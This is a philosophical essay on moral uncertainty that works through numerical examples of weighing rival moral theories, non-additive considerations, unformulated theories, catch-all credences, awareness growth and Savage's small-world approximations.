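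In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, Ross (2006) takes a related approach, in which a person builds complete theories by adding rival theories of rights to a background theory she is sure of. Suppose she is sure that saving a life has a value of 1 unit and losing one has a value of −1. She is unsure how much worse a killing is because it violates the victim's right not to be killed. Her credence is 0.5 that the violation makes it no worse, 0.4 that it makes it 9 units worse, and 0.1 that it makes it 999 units worse. If she could kill one person to save fifty, killing would be better by 49 units on the first theory and by 40 on the second, but worse by 950 on the third. The expected difference is 24.5 + 16 − 95 = −54.5, so she should refrain.

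As in Sepielli's account, the shared background gives the three theories a common unit. Ross defines a theory's disparity as the gap between its best option and the average of the others, and argues that people should consider disparities as well as probabilities when deciding which theory to act on. In this example, the theory with the lowest credence determines the result because its disparity is so large. A yes-or-no question about whether the right adds anything would miss this, because the woman is evenly split on that question but her choice depends mainly on her 0.1 credence that the right adds a great deal.

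### Theories as properties and rankings

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) gives a more general way to describe theories by their considerations. It represents a theory by two components, one that specifies which properties of the options are relevant in each situation and one that ranks sets of those properties. An option is permissible if its set of relevant properties ranks at least as high as that of every available alternative.

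Bernard Williams's story of Jim illustrates doubt about which considerations matter. Jim comes across an army captain who is about to kill ten innocent people. The captain offers to spare nine of them if Jim kills the tenth himself. On a theory that treats only the number of deaths as relevant, Jim must accept, because one death ranks above ten. Another theory adds a second relevant property, that the person choosing would be the killer, and ranks every set of properties that includes it below every set that doesn't, so Jim must refuse.

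Someone unsure what Jim should do could divide her credence between these two descriptions without calling either of them utilitarianism or deontology. This extends the work of Dietrich and List, who discuss uncertainty about facts rather than morality. Dividing her credence this way would record which property she doubts and how she thinks it compares with the others. But a ranking has no numbers, so she could not calculate expected choiceworthiness from it without adding some.

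One way to get numbers is to give each property a fixed positive or negative weight and rank sets of properties by their total weight. Three properties form eight sets, counting the empty one, which can be ranked without ties in 40,320 ways. Fixed weights can produce only 96 of those rankings. Someone who represents her doubts entirely by credences over fixed weights has already ruled out the rest.

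### When considerations affect one another

Adding weights is attractive because, as *A dilemma for reasons additivity* notes, it fits the experience of deliberation, in which considerations seem to favor different choices. It also supports the common practice of testing a consideration by comparing two cases that differ only in that respect.

James Rachels used such a test to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) describes the example, in which two men each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Most people think the second man behaves just as badly as the first. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either.

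Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects that arguments like this assume a factor makes the same difference everywhere. Killing may be worse than letting die in some circumstances but not when the agent wants the victim dead. The example of the two cousins would then be a poor guide to what a doctor may do for a patient in pain.

The assumption affects what someone should learn from the example. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that killing is never worse in itself, 0.3 that it is always worse by a fixed amount, and 0.2 that it is worse only in some circumstances, not including the cousins' cases. She then becomes certain that the two men are equally bad. This rules out the fixed amount, but her credence that killing is at least sometimes worse falls only to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If she had considered only fixed weights, it would have fallen to zero.

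Using expected weights as a shortcut is also unreliable when considerations interact. Suppose hurting a hen is bad by 10 units if animals count, and by 30 units if doing harm is also worse than allowing it. If animals don't count, hurting the hen isn't bad at all, even if doing harm is worse than allowing it. Adding a fixed penalty for doing harm would give the wrong result, because it would apply even if the hen had no moral standing.

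For the woman with 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in traditional Kantianism, the expected badness of hurting the hen is (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6. A second woman could have the same 0.6 credence that animals count and 0.4 that doing harm is worse, but treat the questions as independent. Her credence would be 0.24 that the badness is 30 and 0.36 that it is 10, for an expected badness of 10.8. If hurting the hen would bring a human benefit worth 8, the first woman should do it and the second should not. They differ because the short list of theories omits the animal-rights view.

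A defender of additive weights can reply by redescribing the relevant consideration as "doing harm to a being with moral standing", which can then have a fixed weight. Dietrich and List discuss a similar example from Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. A medium slice is therefore acceptable when a larger one is available but not when it is the largest left. Being the biggest slice on offer has constant significance, even though a slice's size does not.

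These redescriptions are natural, but Dietrich and List show that some redescription will always make the weights add up. In the extreme, one can treat "being this option in this situation" as a property and give it whatever weight produces the desired verdict, but this would only record the verdicts without explaining them. Redescription also increases the number of weights. Ten considerations form 45 pairs, so giving each pair its own weight raises the total from 10 to 55. Giving every combination its own weight would raise it to 1,023.

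Brown replies instead that many supposed counterexamples to additivity count the same thing twice. One is Kant's view that happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if they are vicious. No fixed value for happiness can have both effects. But the propositions "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, since both imply that she is virtuous or happy. Adding their values counts this shared part twice. Brown avoids this by adding the value of "she is virtuous" to that of "she is not virtuous or she is happy", which contains only what the first proposition leaves out. Additivity in this sense is compatible with Kant's view.

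However, this defence does not restore the shortcut. There are as many of Brown's smallest parts as there are complete combinations that they make up, so a person with ten yes-or-no considerations would have to assign values to 1,024 parts. Brown concludes that this kind of additivity places almost no constraint on the value of complete outcomes.

Schwarz also defends the view that a thing's total goodness is the sum of the goodness of its features, but he starts by assuming that some things, perhaps freedom from pain, have ultimate value, which doesn't derive from the value of anything else. On this approach, a feature whose value changes from case to case may not be ultimate. Ruth might decide that a lie is bad only when it betrays someone's trust, and give the weight to betrayal instead. This would help her if she knew which features were ultimate, but people are often unsure which are.

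Particularists think that the search for such features will fail. Berker (2007) explains in *Particular Reasons* that they hold that no finite statement can capture when a feature gives someone a reason to act. If they are right, even 1,023 weights would not be enough. Someone unsure about a few considerations in a particular choice can still weigh them, because she needs to know only how they interact in that case.

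### Being torn without being uncertain

So far, Nora has doubted whether her promise has any weight of its own. But she might instead be a pluralist, who thinks that more than one factor has such weight. She could be certain that both promises and welfare matter and still feel torn about Saturday, because whatever she does will go against something she cares about. She could feel this conflict without being uncertain which moral theory is true.

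A person asked to divide 100 points between "keep your promises" and "do the most good" might put 50 on each to show how important she thinks each consideration is. Reading her answer as credences of 0.5 in two rival theories would then misreport her view. The same kind of reading could misreport the philosophers who accepted two views in the PhilPapers survey.

The mistake is easy to miss because the two states can lead to the same choice. Suppose a second doctor is certain that chimpanzee welfare counts exactly half as much as human welfare. For her, treating only the human is worth 50, splitting the drug is worth 49 + 24.5 = 73.5, and treating only the chimpanzee is worth 50, the same values the first doctor reached by averaging. But the second doctor is certain that splitting the drug is the best option. The first doctor splits it to avoid a serious mistake, though certain that another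 option is better, because treating only the chimpanzee is better if chimpanzees count fully and treating only the human is better if they do not count.

The uncertain Nora and the pluralist also differ in what they have reason to find out. If Nora could learn before Saturday whether promises have weight of their own, there is a 0.6 chance she would learn that they do and keep her promise, which would be worth 20, and a 0.4 chance she would learn that they don't and go to the food bank, which is worth 10. The expected value is 16, compared with 12 if she decides now, so the answer is worth 4 units to her. A pluralist who is certain that the promise weighs 12 would also keep it, but she would think she had nothing to learn, though she may still think she owes the food bank an explanation.

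Some pluralists deny that the two considerations can be compared. Dietrich and List allow for theories on which neither of two sets of properties outranks the other. Such a theory might permit both options, because nothing defeats either, or forbid both, because neither is at least as good as the other. Nora could be certain of either theory. Two equal credences would represent her as unsure which option is better, but she denies that either is better.

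A pluralist who is torn between two considerations can also be uncertain how much they weigh. Suppose Nora is sure that her promise has some weight but thinks that anything from 5 to 19 units is equally likely. The average, 12, exceeds the 10 units of good she could do at the food bank, so she should keep the promise, and she can be 9/14, or about 64%, confident that it outweighs that good. This is real moral uncertainty, and more reflection might reduce it. But Nora is sure that both things matter and doubts only their relative weight, so dividing her credence between two theories that each recognise only one of them would misdescribe her doubt, even if it led her to the right choice on Saturday.

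## Moral theories nobody has formulated

Nora can at least say that she is unsure how much her promise weighs. But the correct moral theory may depend on a consideration that nobody has thought of, or combine familiar ones in a way that nobody has tried. Credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology add up to 1, so they give such a theory zero credence.

### Evidence from past mistakes

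In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that present-day Western societies are probably doing something terrible without realising it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. Almost every past society practised oppressive discrimination, fought unnecessary wars or routinely tortured people, and Williams suspects that many participants sincerely thought they were acting well. The Romans congratulated themselves for abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. He thinks it naive to assume that the present generation is the first to get everything right.

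Williams also argues from the number of ways a society can go wrong. Suppose a woman is 95% confident that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe, 95% confident that high rates of imprisonment are not one, and so on for 15 independent issues. She should be only 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, confident that none of the 15 is a catastrophe. The figure depends on how the issues are connected. If either all 15 were catastrophes or none was, it would be 95%. If no two of them could both be catastrophes, it would be 25%, because the 15 chances of 5% would add up to 75%. Williams thinks that many of the possible mistakes exclude one another, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently.

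These are good reasons to doubt some of the moral verdicts people now accept, but a verdict can be wrong even when someone has already formulated the right theory. A person who has 5% credence that animals count fully has already considered that possible catastrophe. Aristotle defended slavery against people who thought it unjust, so he rejected a better view that somebody had already formulated. Other mistakes are factual. Williams's example of an issue that most readers have never considered is that each human brain might contain two conscious minds, one of which takes orders from the other. If so, there would be some 300 million slaves in the United States. But discovering them would take neuroscience, and any theory on which slavery is wrong could already imply that their treatment is wrong.

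### Unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of, only for later scientists to think of a very different one that the old evidence supported just as well. Mechanics, for example, passed from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton and then to today's physics. At each stage, the available evidence also strongly supported the later theories, which scientists had not yet thought of. He concludes that today's best theories probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of.

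Many philosophers of science reply that a merely possible rival is no reason to give up a good theory. Philip Kitcher asks sceptics to produce the rival first, so that scientists can judge how serious it is. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) denies that history provides evidence of plausible unconceived theories in particular fields of science. But it also argues that those who believe in current theories need evidence that such rivals are unlikely to exist.

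In 1700, nobody had formulated Bentham's utilitarianism or Kant's Categorical Imperative, although much of what philosophers now cite in support of them, such as the badness of pain or the wrongness of exploiting people, was already familiar. Someone at the time who divided all their credence among existing moral theories would have left none for two of the most influential theories of the next three centuries.

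Unlike physicists, who gave up Aristotle's mechanics, moral philosophers have kept most of their old theories. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, had slightly more support than deontology or consequentialism. So the history of ethics shows that the list of serious theories keeps growing, but not that each new theory was closer to the truth than the last. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* finds a similar weakness in the related argument that rival moral theories often support the same verdicts for incompatible reasons. The most detailed case study for this is Parfit's attempt to unite three theories, and the book calls one example a meagre basis for a general conclusion.

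Ethics also differs from physics in its evidence. A physicist can test a theory against measurements that its opponents accept. The nearest equivalent in ethics is a verdict about a case, such as that David must not kill his healthy patient. Baumann (2022), in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, points out that realists and antirealists about science agree on the facts about observable things, whereas antirealists about morality deny that there are any truths about which acts are right. Even people who accept such truths may overlook the same things in their verdicts as in their theories. A Roman who tested moral theories against his own judgements would have found support for the ones that permitted slavery.

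Unformulated theories are a worse problem in ethics than in science, because no experiment shows where a moral theory stops being reliable. Engineers can go on using Newton's mechanics, although it is false, because experiments have shown where it is accurate enough.

The analogy also assumes that there is a correct theory for someone to find. *Arguments for moral indefinability* suggests that there may be no theory that gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma and is also as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as people want. Particularists have a similar doubt. There could still be a true answer in each case, and one of Lloyd's maximal theories would contain all those answers, but nobody could ever write that theory down, so it would be missing from every list however long philosophers worked on it.

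So it is reasonable to keep some credence for theories outside the list. Neither history nor the analogy with science determines how much.

### A credence without a score

The obvious way to include unknown theories is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. Suppose a woman must choose between options A and B. She has 0.5 credence in a version of utilitarianism, 0.3 in a version of deontology and 0.2 in the catch-all.

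| | Credence | A's lead over B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Deontology | 0.3 | −8 | −2.4 |
| Catch-all | 0.2 | *d* | 0.2*d* |

The two named theories together contribute 2.6 to A's expected lead over B. A's full expected lead is 2.6 + 0.2*d*, where *d* is A's average lead over B across all the unknown theories. B therefore has the higher expected value only if *d* is below −13. We can assign a credence to the catch-all, "neither of these theories is true", but it doesn't imply any value for *d* because it doesn't specify how good any act is.

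People often avoid the difficulty by dropping the catch-all and rescaling the other credences to add up to 1. Dividing 0.5 and 0.3 by 0.8 gives 0.625 and 0.375, so A's lead becomes (0.625 × 10) − (0.375 × 8) = 3.25. This is the lead A has when *d* is 0, which is 2.6, divided by 0.8. Dividing every lead by the same positive number can't change which option comes first, so ignoring unknown theories leads to the same choice as assuming that they are on average indifferent between the options. That assumption may be reasonable, but people who drop the catch-all make it without noticing.

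The woman could instead assume that unknown theories resemble the ones she knows. If she sets *d* to 3.25, the average lead across the named theories, she will again choose A. Or she could estimate the value of A and B directly, as Carr proposes, and allow for unknown theories in her estimate. But she would still need a reason to adjust it in either direction.

Karni and Vierø (2014) offer a more formal method. They model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and assign a utility to these unimaginable outcomes based on how such people choose. This could describe someone's attitude to the unknown, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what she should choose, because the method has to start from her choices.

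The threshold of 13 also depends on how much credence she gives the catch-all. If she keeps the named theories in the ratio of 5 to 3 but gives the catch-all only 0.05, it would have to favour B by more than 61.75 to reverse the choice. If she gives it 0.5, anything above 3.25 would be enough. Few people could explain why their leftover credence should be 0.05 rather than 0.5.

Some other rules limit the effect of unknown theories. Under My Favourite Option, A has at least a 0.5 chance of being the right choice, and B has at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the catch-all can produce a tie but never a win for B. The same is true of variance voting, because with two options it counts only their order. Expected choiceworthiness sets no such limit, because an unknown theory's scores could be arbitrarily large. If just 1% of the catch-all's credence belonged to a theory that favoured B by 2,000 units,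 that theory would add 0.002 × 2,000 = 4 to B's side, more than A's lead of 2.6. A theory that favoured A by 2,000 units could cancel this if she had a reason to think the two theories were equally likely.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the catch-all makes sense to the person who is supposed to believe in it. They argue that to understand "something else", she would need some grasp of the full range of possibilities, and by assumption she can't describe part of that range. They concede that people can have credences in vague claims, and so perhaps in a catch-all, but they don't think it's obvious that rationality requires this. In ethics, the catch-all seems clear enough, since anyone who understands utilitarianism can understand the claim that it is false. It is less clear what the catch-all implies about A and B.

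### Learning when the truth is not on the list

A catch-all is more useful for learning than for choosing. By Bayes' theorem, a person's new credence in a theory is her old credence multiplied by

(probability of the evidence if the theory is true) / (overall probability of the evidence).

Bayesian updating multiplies a person's old credence in a theory to get the new one, so a credence of zero stays at zero however well the theory explains the evidence. The problem is worse for a theory she has never thought of, because she has no credence in it to multiply.

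The theories on the list, meanwhile, can gain credence they don't deserve. Suppose Alice has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and tests both against her own judgements about a long series of cases in which someone harms one person to prevent greater harm to others. She expects to judge 20% of these acts wrong if utilitarianism is true and 90% if deontology is true. In fact, a theory she has never heard of is true, and it leads her to judge 60 of the first 100 acts wrong.

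Each judgement of "wrong" multiplies the odds in favour of deontology by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each judgement of "not wrong" divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. After 60 judgements of "wrong" and 40 of "not wrong", the odds have grown by a factor of 4.5⁶⁰/8⁴⁰, or about 1,170, and her credence in deontology has risen from 40% to 99.9%. Yet deontology fits her judgements very badly. If it were true, the chance that she would judge 60 or fewer of the 100 acts wrong would be less than one in a trillion. Her credence in it rises because the only alternative fits even worse.

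The statistician Robert Berk proved a general result of this kind in 1966. For a finite list that omits the truth, it says that a Bayesian learner's credence will almost certainly approach 1 in the closest entry, provided that

- the observations are independent and all come from the same unchanging source,
- the learner starts with some credence in the closest entry,
- that entry does not treat as impossible anything that actually happens, and
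- no other entry is equally close.

"Closest" means with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This is the average, weighting outcomes by their true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to the probability the entry assigns it. If several entries tie, the learner's credence ends up on the tied group but may never settle on one of them. Infinite lists need further technical conditions.

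Moral judgements rarely meet these conditions. Alice may judge fifty similar cases the same way out of a single habit, so her fifty judgements are closer to one observation than to fifty. Her standards may also change over time. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people who reflect on morality will become certain of a false theory, but it does show that growing confidence is no evidence that the list is complete. The entry that is closest in Berk's sense may also be a bad guide to action. It could predict most of Alice's judgements well and still be badly wrong about a few rare choices with very high stakes.

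A catch-all can prevent the mistake if Alice has even a vague idea of what to expect when neither theory is true. Suppose she gives the catch-all a credence of 1%, and thinks that if it is true, every number of "wrong" judgements from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The probability of exactly 60 is 1/101, or about 1%, if the catch-all is true, compared with about 2 in a quadrillion if deontology is true. After the 100 cases, she will be almost certain that neither of her theories is true. She still won't know what to do, because her prediction about the evidence doesn't include scores for her options.

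### Adding a new theory

Suppose somebody now formulates the missing theory. Philosophers and economists use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a hypothesis one had not thought of before. Bayes' theorem does not cover this, because it applies only to redistributing credence among hypotheses people already have.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this case. One of their examples is the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, when hospital doctors stood the legs of beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water, a link that the doctors had not conceived of. Karni and Vierø argue that people who make such discoveries need not discard everything they believed before. They should move credence to the new possibilities proportionally, so that the ratios between their old credences stay the same.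 For two old hypotheses *H*₁ and *H*₂, with *c* for credences before the discovery and *c*⁺ for credences after it, the rule is

*c*(*H*₁)/*c*(*H*₂) = *c*⁺(*H*₁)/*c*⁺(*H*₂).

They derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main one is that a discovery should not change how someone ranks two acts if both have the same consequence in every situation she had not previously considered possible.

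Suppose the woman choosing between A and B had dropped the catch-all, which left her with credences of 0.625 in utilitarianism and 0.375 in deontology. She then reads about a new theory, N, and gives it a credence of 0.2. Under the rule, her credences in the old theories fall to 0.5 and 0.3, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3. Unlike the catch-all, N has scores for A and B. If it favours B by 20 units, A's lead becomes 2.6 − (0.2 × 20) = −1.4, and she should switch to B.

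The rule does not determine how much credence N should get, and here the choice between A and B depends on that credence. With N favouring B by 20, B comes out ahead if N has more than about 14% credence, and A comes out ahead if it has less. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesianism does not determine people's initial credences either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it does not help her choose between A and B.

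If she had kept the catch-all at 0.2, she could take N's credence from it and leave her other credences unchanged. For example, N might get 0.12, with 0.08 left for theories still unknown. This also preserves the ratio, but only if N deserves no more than 0.2. If she found N convincing enough for a credence of 0.35, she would have to conclude that her catch-all had been too small.

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may hold for theories that exclude one another, but deny that it holds in general. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening she said she was working late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which had not occurred to you. You should now raise the probability that the two are just good friends relative to the probability that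 they are having an affair. The ratio changes because the new possibility supports the first hypothesis over the second.

The same thing happens to the woman's credences about A and B. Before she read about N, her credence was 0.625 that A is better and 0.375 that B is. Afterwards both are 0.5, since N favours B. The ratio of her credences in the two original theories hasn't changed, but the ratio of her credences in the two verdicts has gone from 5:3 to 1:1. No rule could preserve both ratios unless she gave N no credence. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore a plausible rule for complete moral theories, but it can't also govern doubts about particular cases.

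A weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity, would handle this example. It requires only that her credences stay the same on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. If she assumes that N is false, she is still 0.625 confident that A is better. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the rule always holds when people add a new possibility (expansion), but argue that it fails when people notice a distinction within the old ones (refinement).

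In their example of refinement, a person wonders whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, then realises that its language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Noticing the distinction therefore makes her more confident that the film is a thriller, although she has learned nothing new about the cinema.

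Moral distinctions can have the same effect. Suppose Alice has never noticed that utilitarians can count either total or average welfare. Once she does, she sees that on the total view, a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. On the average view, adding happy people could make things worse if they were slightly less happy than everyone else. She finds both results hard to accept, and her credence in utilitarianism falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The lost credence hasn't gone to a new theory, because what she called "utilitarianism" already included both views. Awareness Rigidity would require her credence to stay at 0.6.

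A defender of the rule could divide the change into two steps. Alice first notices the distinction, which leaves her credence at 0.6, and then learns that both versions have implications she dislikes. Steele and Stefánsson reject this kind of defence as artificial, because the second step would be an unexplained change of mind. Their objection is less convincing in Alice's case than in the cinema example, since working out what a theory implies takes further thought and could easily happen a week later. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates a different pair of stages. He argues that we must explain how a person's set of possibilities changes before we can say how she should spread her credence over the new set.

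New theories can also eliminate old ones. Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), extended the original model so that a discovery can reduce the probability of some old possibilities to zero. This might happen if N turned out to be a corrected version of the woman's deontology, and she saw no reason to believe the old version any more. She could then transfer all of her 0.3 credence in it to N and leave her credence in utilitarianism unchanged. Someone adding a moral theory to her list therefore has to ask how it relates to each theory already there. If it is a complete rival to all of them, keeping the ratios between her old credences is a sensible default.

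### Acting before anyone finds the theory

The usual methods of hedging work badly for a moral theory that nobody has formulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One of two drugs would cure him and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. A third drug would relieve the condition without curing it. Jill should prescribe the third, even though it is certainly not the best. She can play safe because she knows what each drug might do, whereas nobody knows which option is safe under an unformulated moral theory.

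Williams makes a similar point about whole societies. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and avoiding one mistake makes the other more likely. Money spent on protecting the environment cannot be spent on feeding the hungry. He also sees no way to hedge against being wrong about an issue nobody has considered. Doing as little as possible would not be safe either, because the neglected duty might be a duty to help.

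Williams recommends preparing for the discovery instead. A society should speed up moral and scientific inquiry so that it finds its mistakes sooner, and stay flexible enough to correct them. It could set aside money to compensate people it turns out to have wronged, and write laws that expire unless legislators renew them. It should avoid measures like the Corwin Amendment, which would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. The US Congress passed it in 1861, but too few states ratified it. Williams thinks that even defenders of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong.

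One objection is that an unknown theory could favour acting at once, or making an irreversible choice, as easily as waiting. If total ignorance gives no reason to prefer B to A, it seems to give no reason to prefer delay either.

The objection leaves out the value of being able to respond to what one learns. Suppose the woman's choice between A and B is irreversible, but she can postpone it. She thinks that if an unknown theory is true, it is equally likely to favour A by 20 or B by 20. If she waits, she will find out whether an unknown theory is true and, if so, which option it favours.

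| What she finds out | Probability | Choice after waiting | Gain over choosing A now |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the named theories is true | 0.8 | A | 0 |
| An unknown theory is true and favours A | 0.1 | A | 0 |
| An unknown theory is true and favours B | 0.1 | B | 20 |

The expected gain from waiting is 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, so she should wait if she would lose less than that by delaying. The two unknown possibilities would cancel out if she had to choose between A and B today, but not when she can wait, because she would change her choice in one case and keep it in the other.

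However, the unknown theory might condemn the delay itself. If it made waiting worse by 10 units, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 10 = 2, which would cancel the gain. She can ignore that possibility only if she thinks an unknown theory is as likely to favour the delay as to condemn it. The gain also depends on her chance of finding the theory. If waiting had only a 1 in 20 chance of revealing anything, the expected gain would fall to 0.1 units, and a fairly small loss from waiting would be reason enough to act now.

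Reserving some credence is therefore useful in practice even for someone who treats the catch-all as indifferent between A and B. If she had rescaled her credences to 0.625 and 0.375, leaving none for unknown theories, she would have had no reason to accept a delay that could reveal a theory favouring B. A person can also add a new theory to her list when she thinks of one, unlike software with a fixed list.

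Past moral mistakes may provide a little evidence about what the unknown theories in the catch-all would require. Many of Williams's historical examples involve people who denied others the respect they were owed, so one might expect an unknown theory to widen moral concern. But he also describes how a society could extend moral concern too far. If fetuses have no moral significance, a culture that teaches women to continue unwanted pregnancies may be disrupting about a million lives a year in the United States for no good reason. Williams also suggests that moral inquiry could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, including less privacy and less medical care for the elderly, but he admits that these measures might be wrongs that later generations have to reverse.

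## A short list as an approximation

A list of two theories leaves out versions, considerations and theories nobody has formulated, but it can still be defended on the grounds that every model of a decision leaves out almost everything. A driver planning a long trip may consider only "snow" and "no snow", ignore the wind and the chance of a puncture, and still choose sensibly. By the same reasoning, a short list of theories is good enough to guide a moral choice if a more detailed model would recommend the same act, even if the list doesn't accurately describe anyone's doubts.

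### Small worlds and the grand world

The statistician Leonard Savage, who published the standard axioms for maximising subjective expected utility in 1954, faced the same problem with ordinary decisions. In one of his examples, a man has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is deciding what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Savage called a simple table of this decision, with three acts and two states of the egg, a small world. In the grand world, the table would distinguish every possibility that could matter to the man. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, takes one step in that direction by supposing that a guest can tell fresh eggs from stale ones, so that "a six-egg omelette" could be either of two different meals.

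For a small world to meet Savage's condition for adequacy, the probability of each of its states must equal the total probability of the grand-world states it covers. The value of each of its outcomes must also equal the expected value of everything the outcome might turn out to involve.

In a moral decision, theories take the place of the states of the egg. Suppose Alice promised her dying uncle that she would spend the £5,000 he left her on a memorial bench, and now wonders whether to give the money to a malaria charity instead. She still has 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, but this time she divides each family in two:

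| | Credence | Lead of the charity over the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.45 | 10 |
| Rule utilitarianism | 0.15 | −6 |
| Deontology with exceptions | 0.30 | −4 |
| Strict deontology | 0.10 | −20 |

The charity's expected lead is 4.5 − 0.9 − 1.2 − 2 = 0.4, so she should give the money away. A two-entry list satisfies Savage's condition if it scores each family by its weighted average, which is 6 for utilitarianism and −8 for deontology. The lead is then (0.6 × 6) − (0.4 × 8) = 0.4, as before. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, use the term "partition invariance" to mean that the level of detail does not change the result.

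But Alice can calculate those averages only if she has the longer list. Without it, she would probably score the best-known version of each theory. If she used act utilitarianism and strict deontology to represent their families, the charity's lead would be (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2, and she would buy the bench.

Under some other rules, even the right averages are not enough. Variance voting can depend on how one groups theories, and Thoma and Weisberg show that Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a rule for people who dislike risk, has a similar problem. Their example is a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 2. The arithmetic is the same if these are an option's scores on three moral theories. The rule starts with the worst score and adds each improvement, multiplied here by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. The option is worth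 0 + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Merging the two lowest outcomes and giving them their own risk-weighted value of 1/4 lowers the total to 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. So someone who is especially cautious about moral risk has less reason to trust a short list than someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness.

The condition on probabilities is also hard to check. As Shafer pointed out, nobody can verify that the probabilities in a small world match those in the grand world. We can get the small-world probabilities by adding up grand-world ones or by inferring them from a person's choices, and Savage realised that the two methods can disagree. Suppose one unit on Alice's deontological scale is worth two on her utilitarian scale. She will then choose the option that maximises 0.6*u* + 0.8*d*, where *u* and *d* are its scores on the two theories. Dividing by 1.4 gives 0.43*u* + 0.57*d*, which ranks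 the options in the same order. An observer who assumed that the units were equal would conclude that her credence in deontology is 0.57, when it is 0.4. The observer's model would predict these choices correctly but might go wrong once Alice heard a new argument.

Savage did not think people could plan their lives in the grand world. He wrote that planning even a picnic that way is "utterly beyond our power", a remark his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). Binmore's *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) reports that Savage also called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. Binmore explains that the axioms require only consistency. Savage assumed that people would first consider everything they might later learn and revise their snap judgements until they fitted together. In ethics, that would mean considering every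 argument one might ever hear.

Binmore compares economists who apply the theory everywhere to people who insist that the earth is flat. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but those of a triangle covering a large part of the globe can add up to far more. The comparison also supports using short lists modestly, since flat geometry is accurate enough to measure a field. Quiggin (2008) derives conditions under which a person whose awareness is still growing can rely on her current small world. These conditions separate the propositions she is aware of from those she is not. Moral discoveries often break that separation, for example when someone learns that a theory she already accepts has an implication she finds repugnant.

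*Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that do not fit into a small world. People may be unable to settle on a single set of probabilities, to say which consequence follows in a given state, or to list all the states. Alice could have all three problems with her list. She may have no exact credence in utilitarianism, the name "utilitarianism" does not determine a score for the bench, and the true theory may be missing from it.

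### Why use famous theories?

Binmore's account of consistency suggests one reason to put famous theories on the list. Philosophers have spent generations checking utilitarianism and Kantianism for contradictions, working out their implications and revising them, which nobody has done for a view that Alice made up last week. Famous theories also link many cases, so what she learns about promises can change her mind about lies. Other people can inspect famous theories too. If Alice appeals to Kant, a friend can tell her that she has misunderstood his view of promises, but the friend has much less to dispute if she reports only a 0.7 credence that giving the money away is wrong.

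A theory can become famous without being probable, because it is simple, contrasts sharply with its rivals, or has startling implications. Bentham's utilitarianism has all three features, yet few philosophers accept it unaltered. Pluralism was the most common write-in answer to the PhilPapers question on normative ethics, but it is rarely on short lists, perhaps because it has no single standard version. Fame is some evidence of plausibility, since philosophers tend to develop views they take seriously, but it is not a good reason to divide all of one's credence between two well-known views.

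A defender might reply that sharply contrasting theories are useful because they mark the ends of a range. If act utilitarianism and strict deontology agree about a choice, the views between them will often agree too. But a view that combines parts of two theories can fall outside the range, as the animal-rights view may when the choice is whether to hurt a hen.

### How precise is moral doubt?

If *p* is Alice's credence in utilitarianism, the charity's lead is 6*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 8. This is positive when *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Her choice therefore depends on whether her credence is 0.6 or 0.55, and few people could explain why theirs was one rather than the other.

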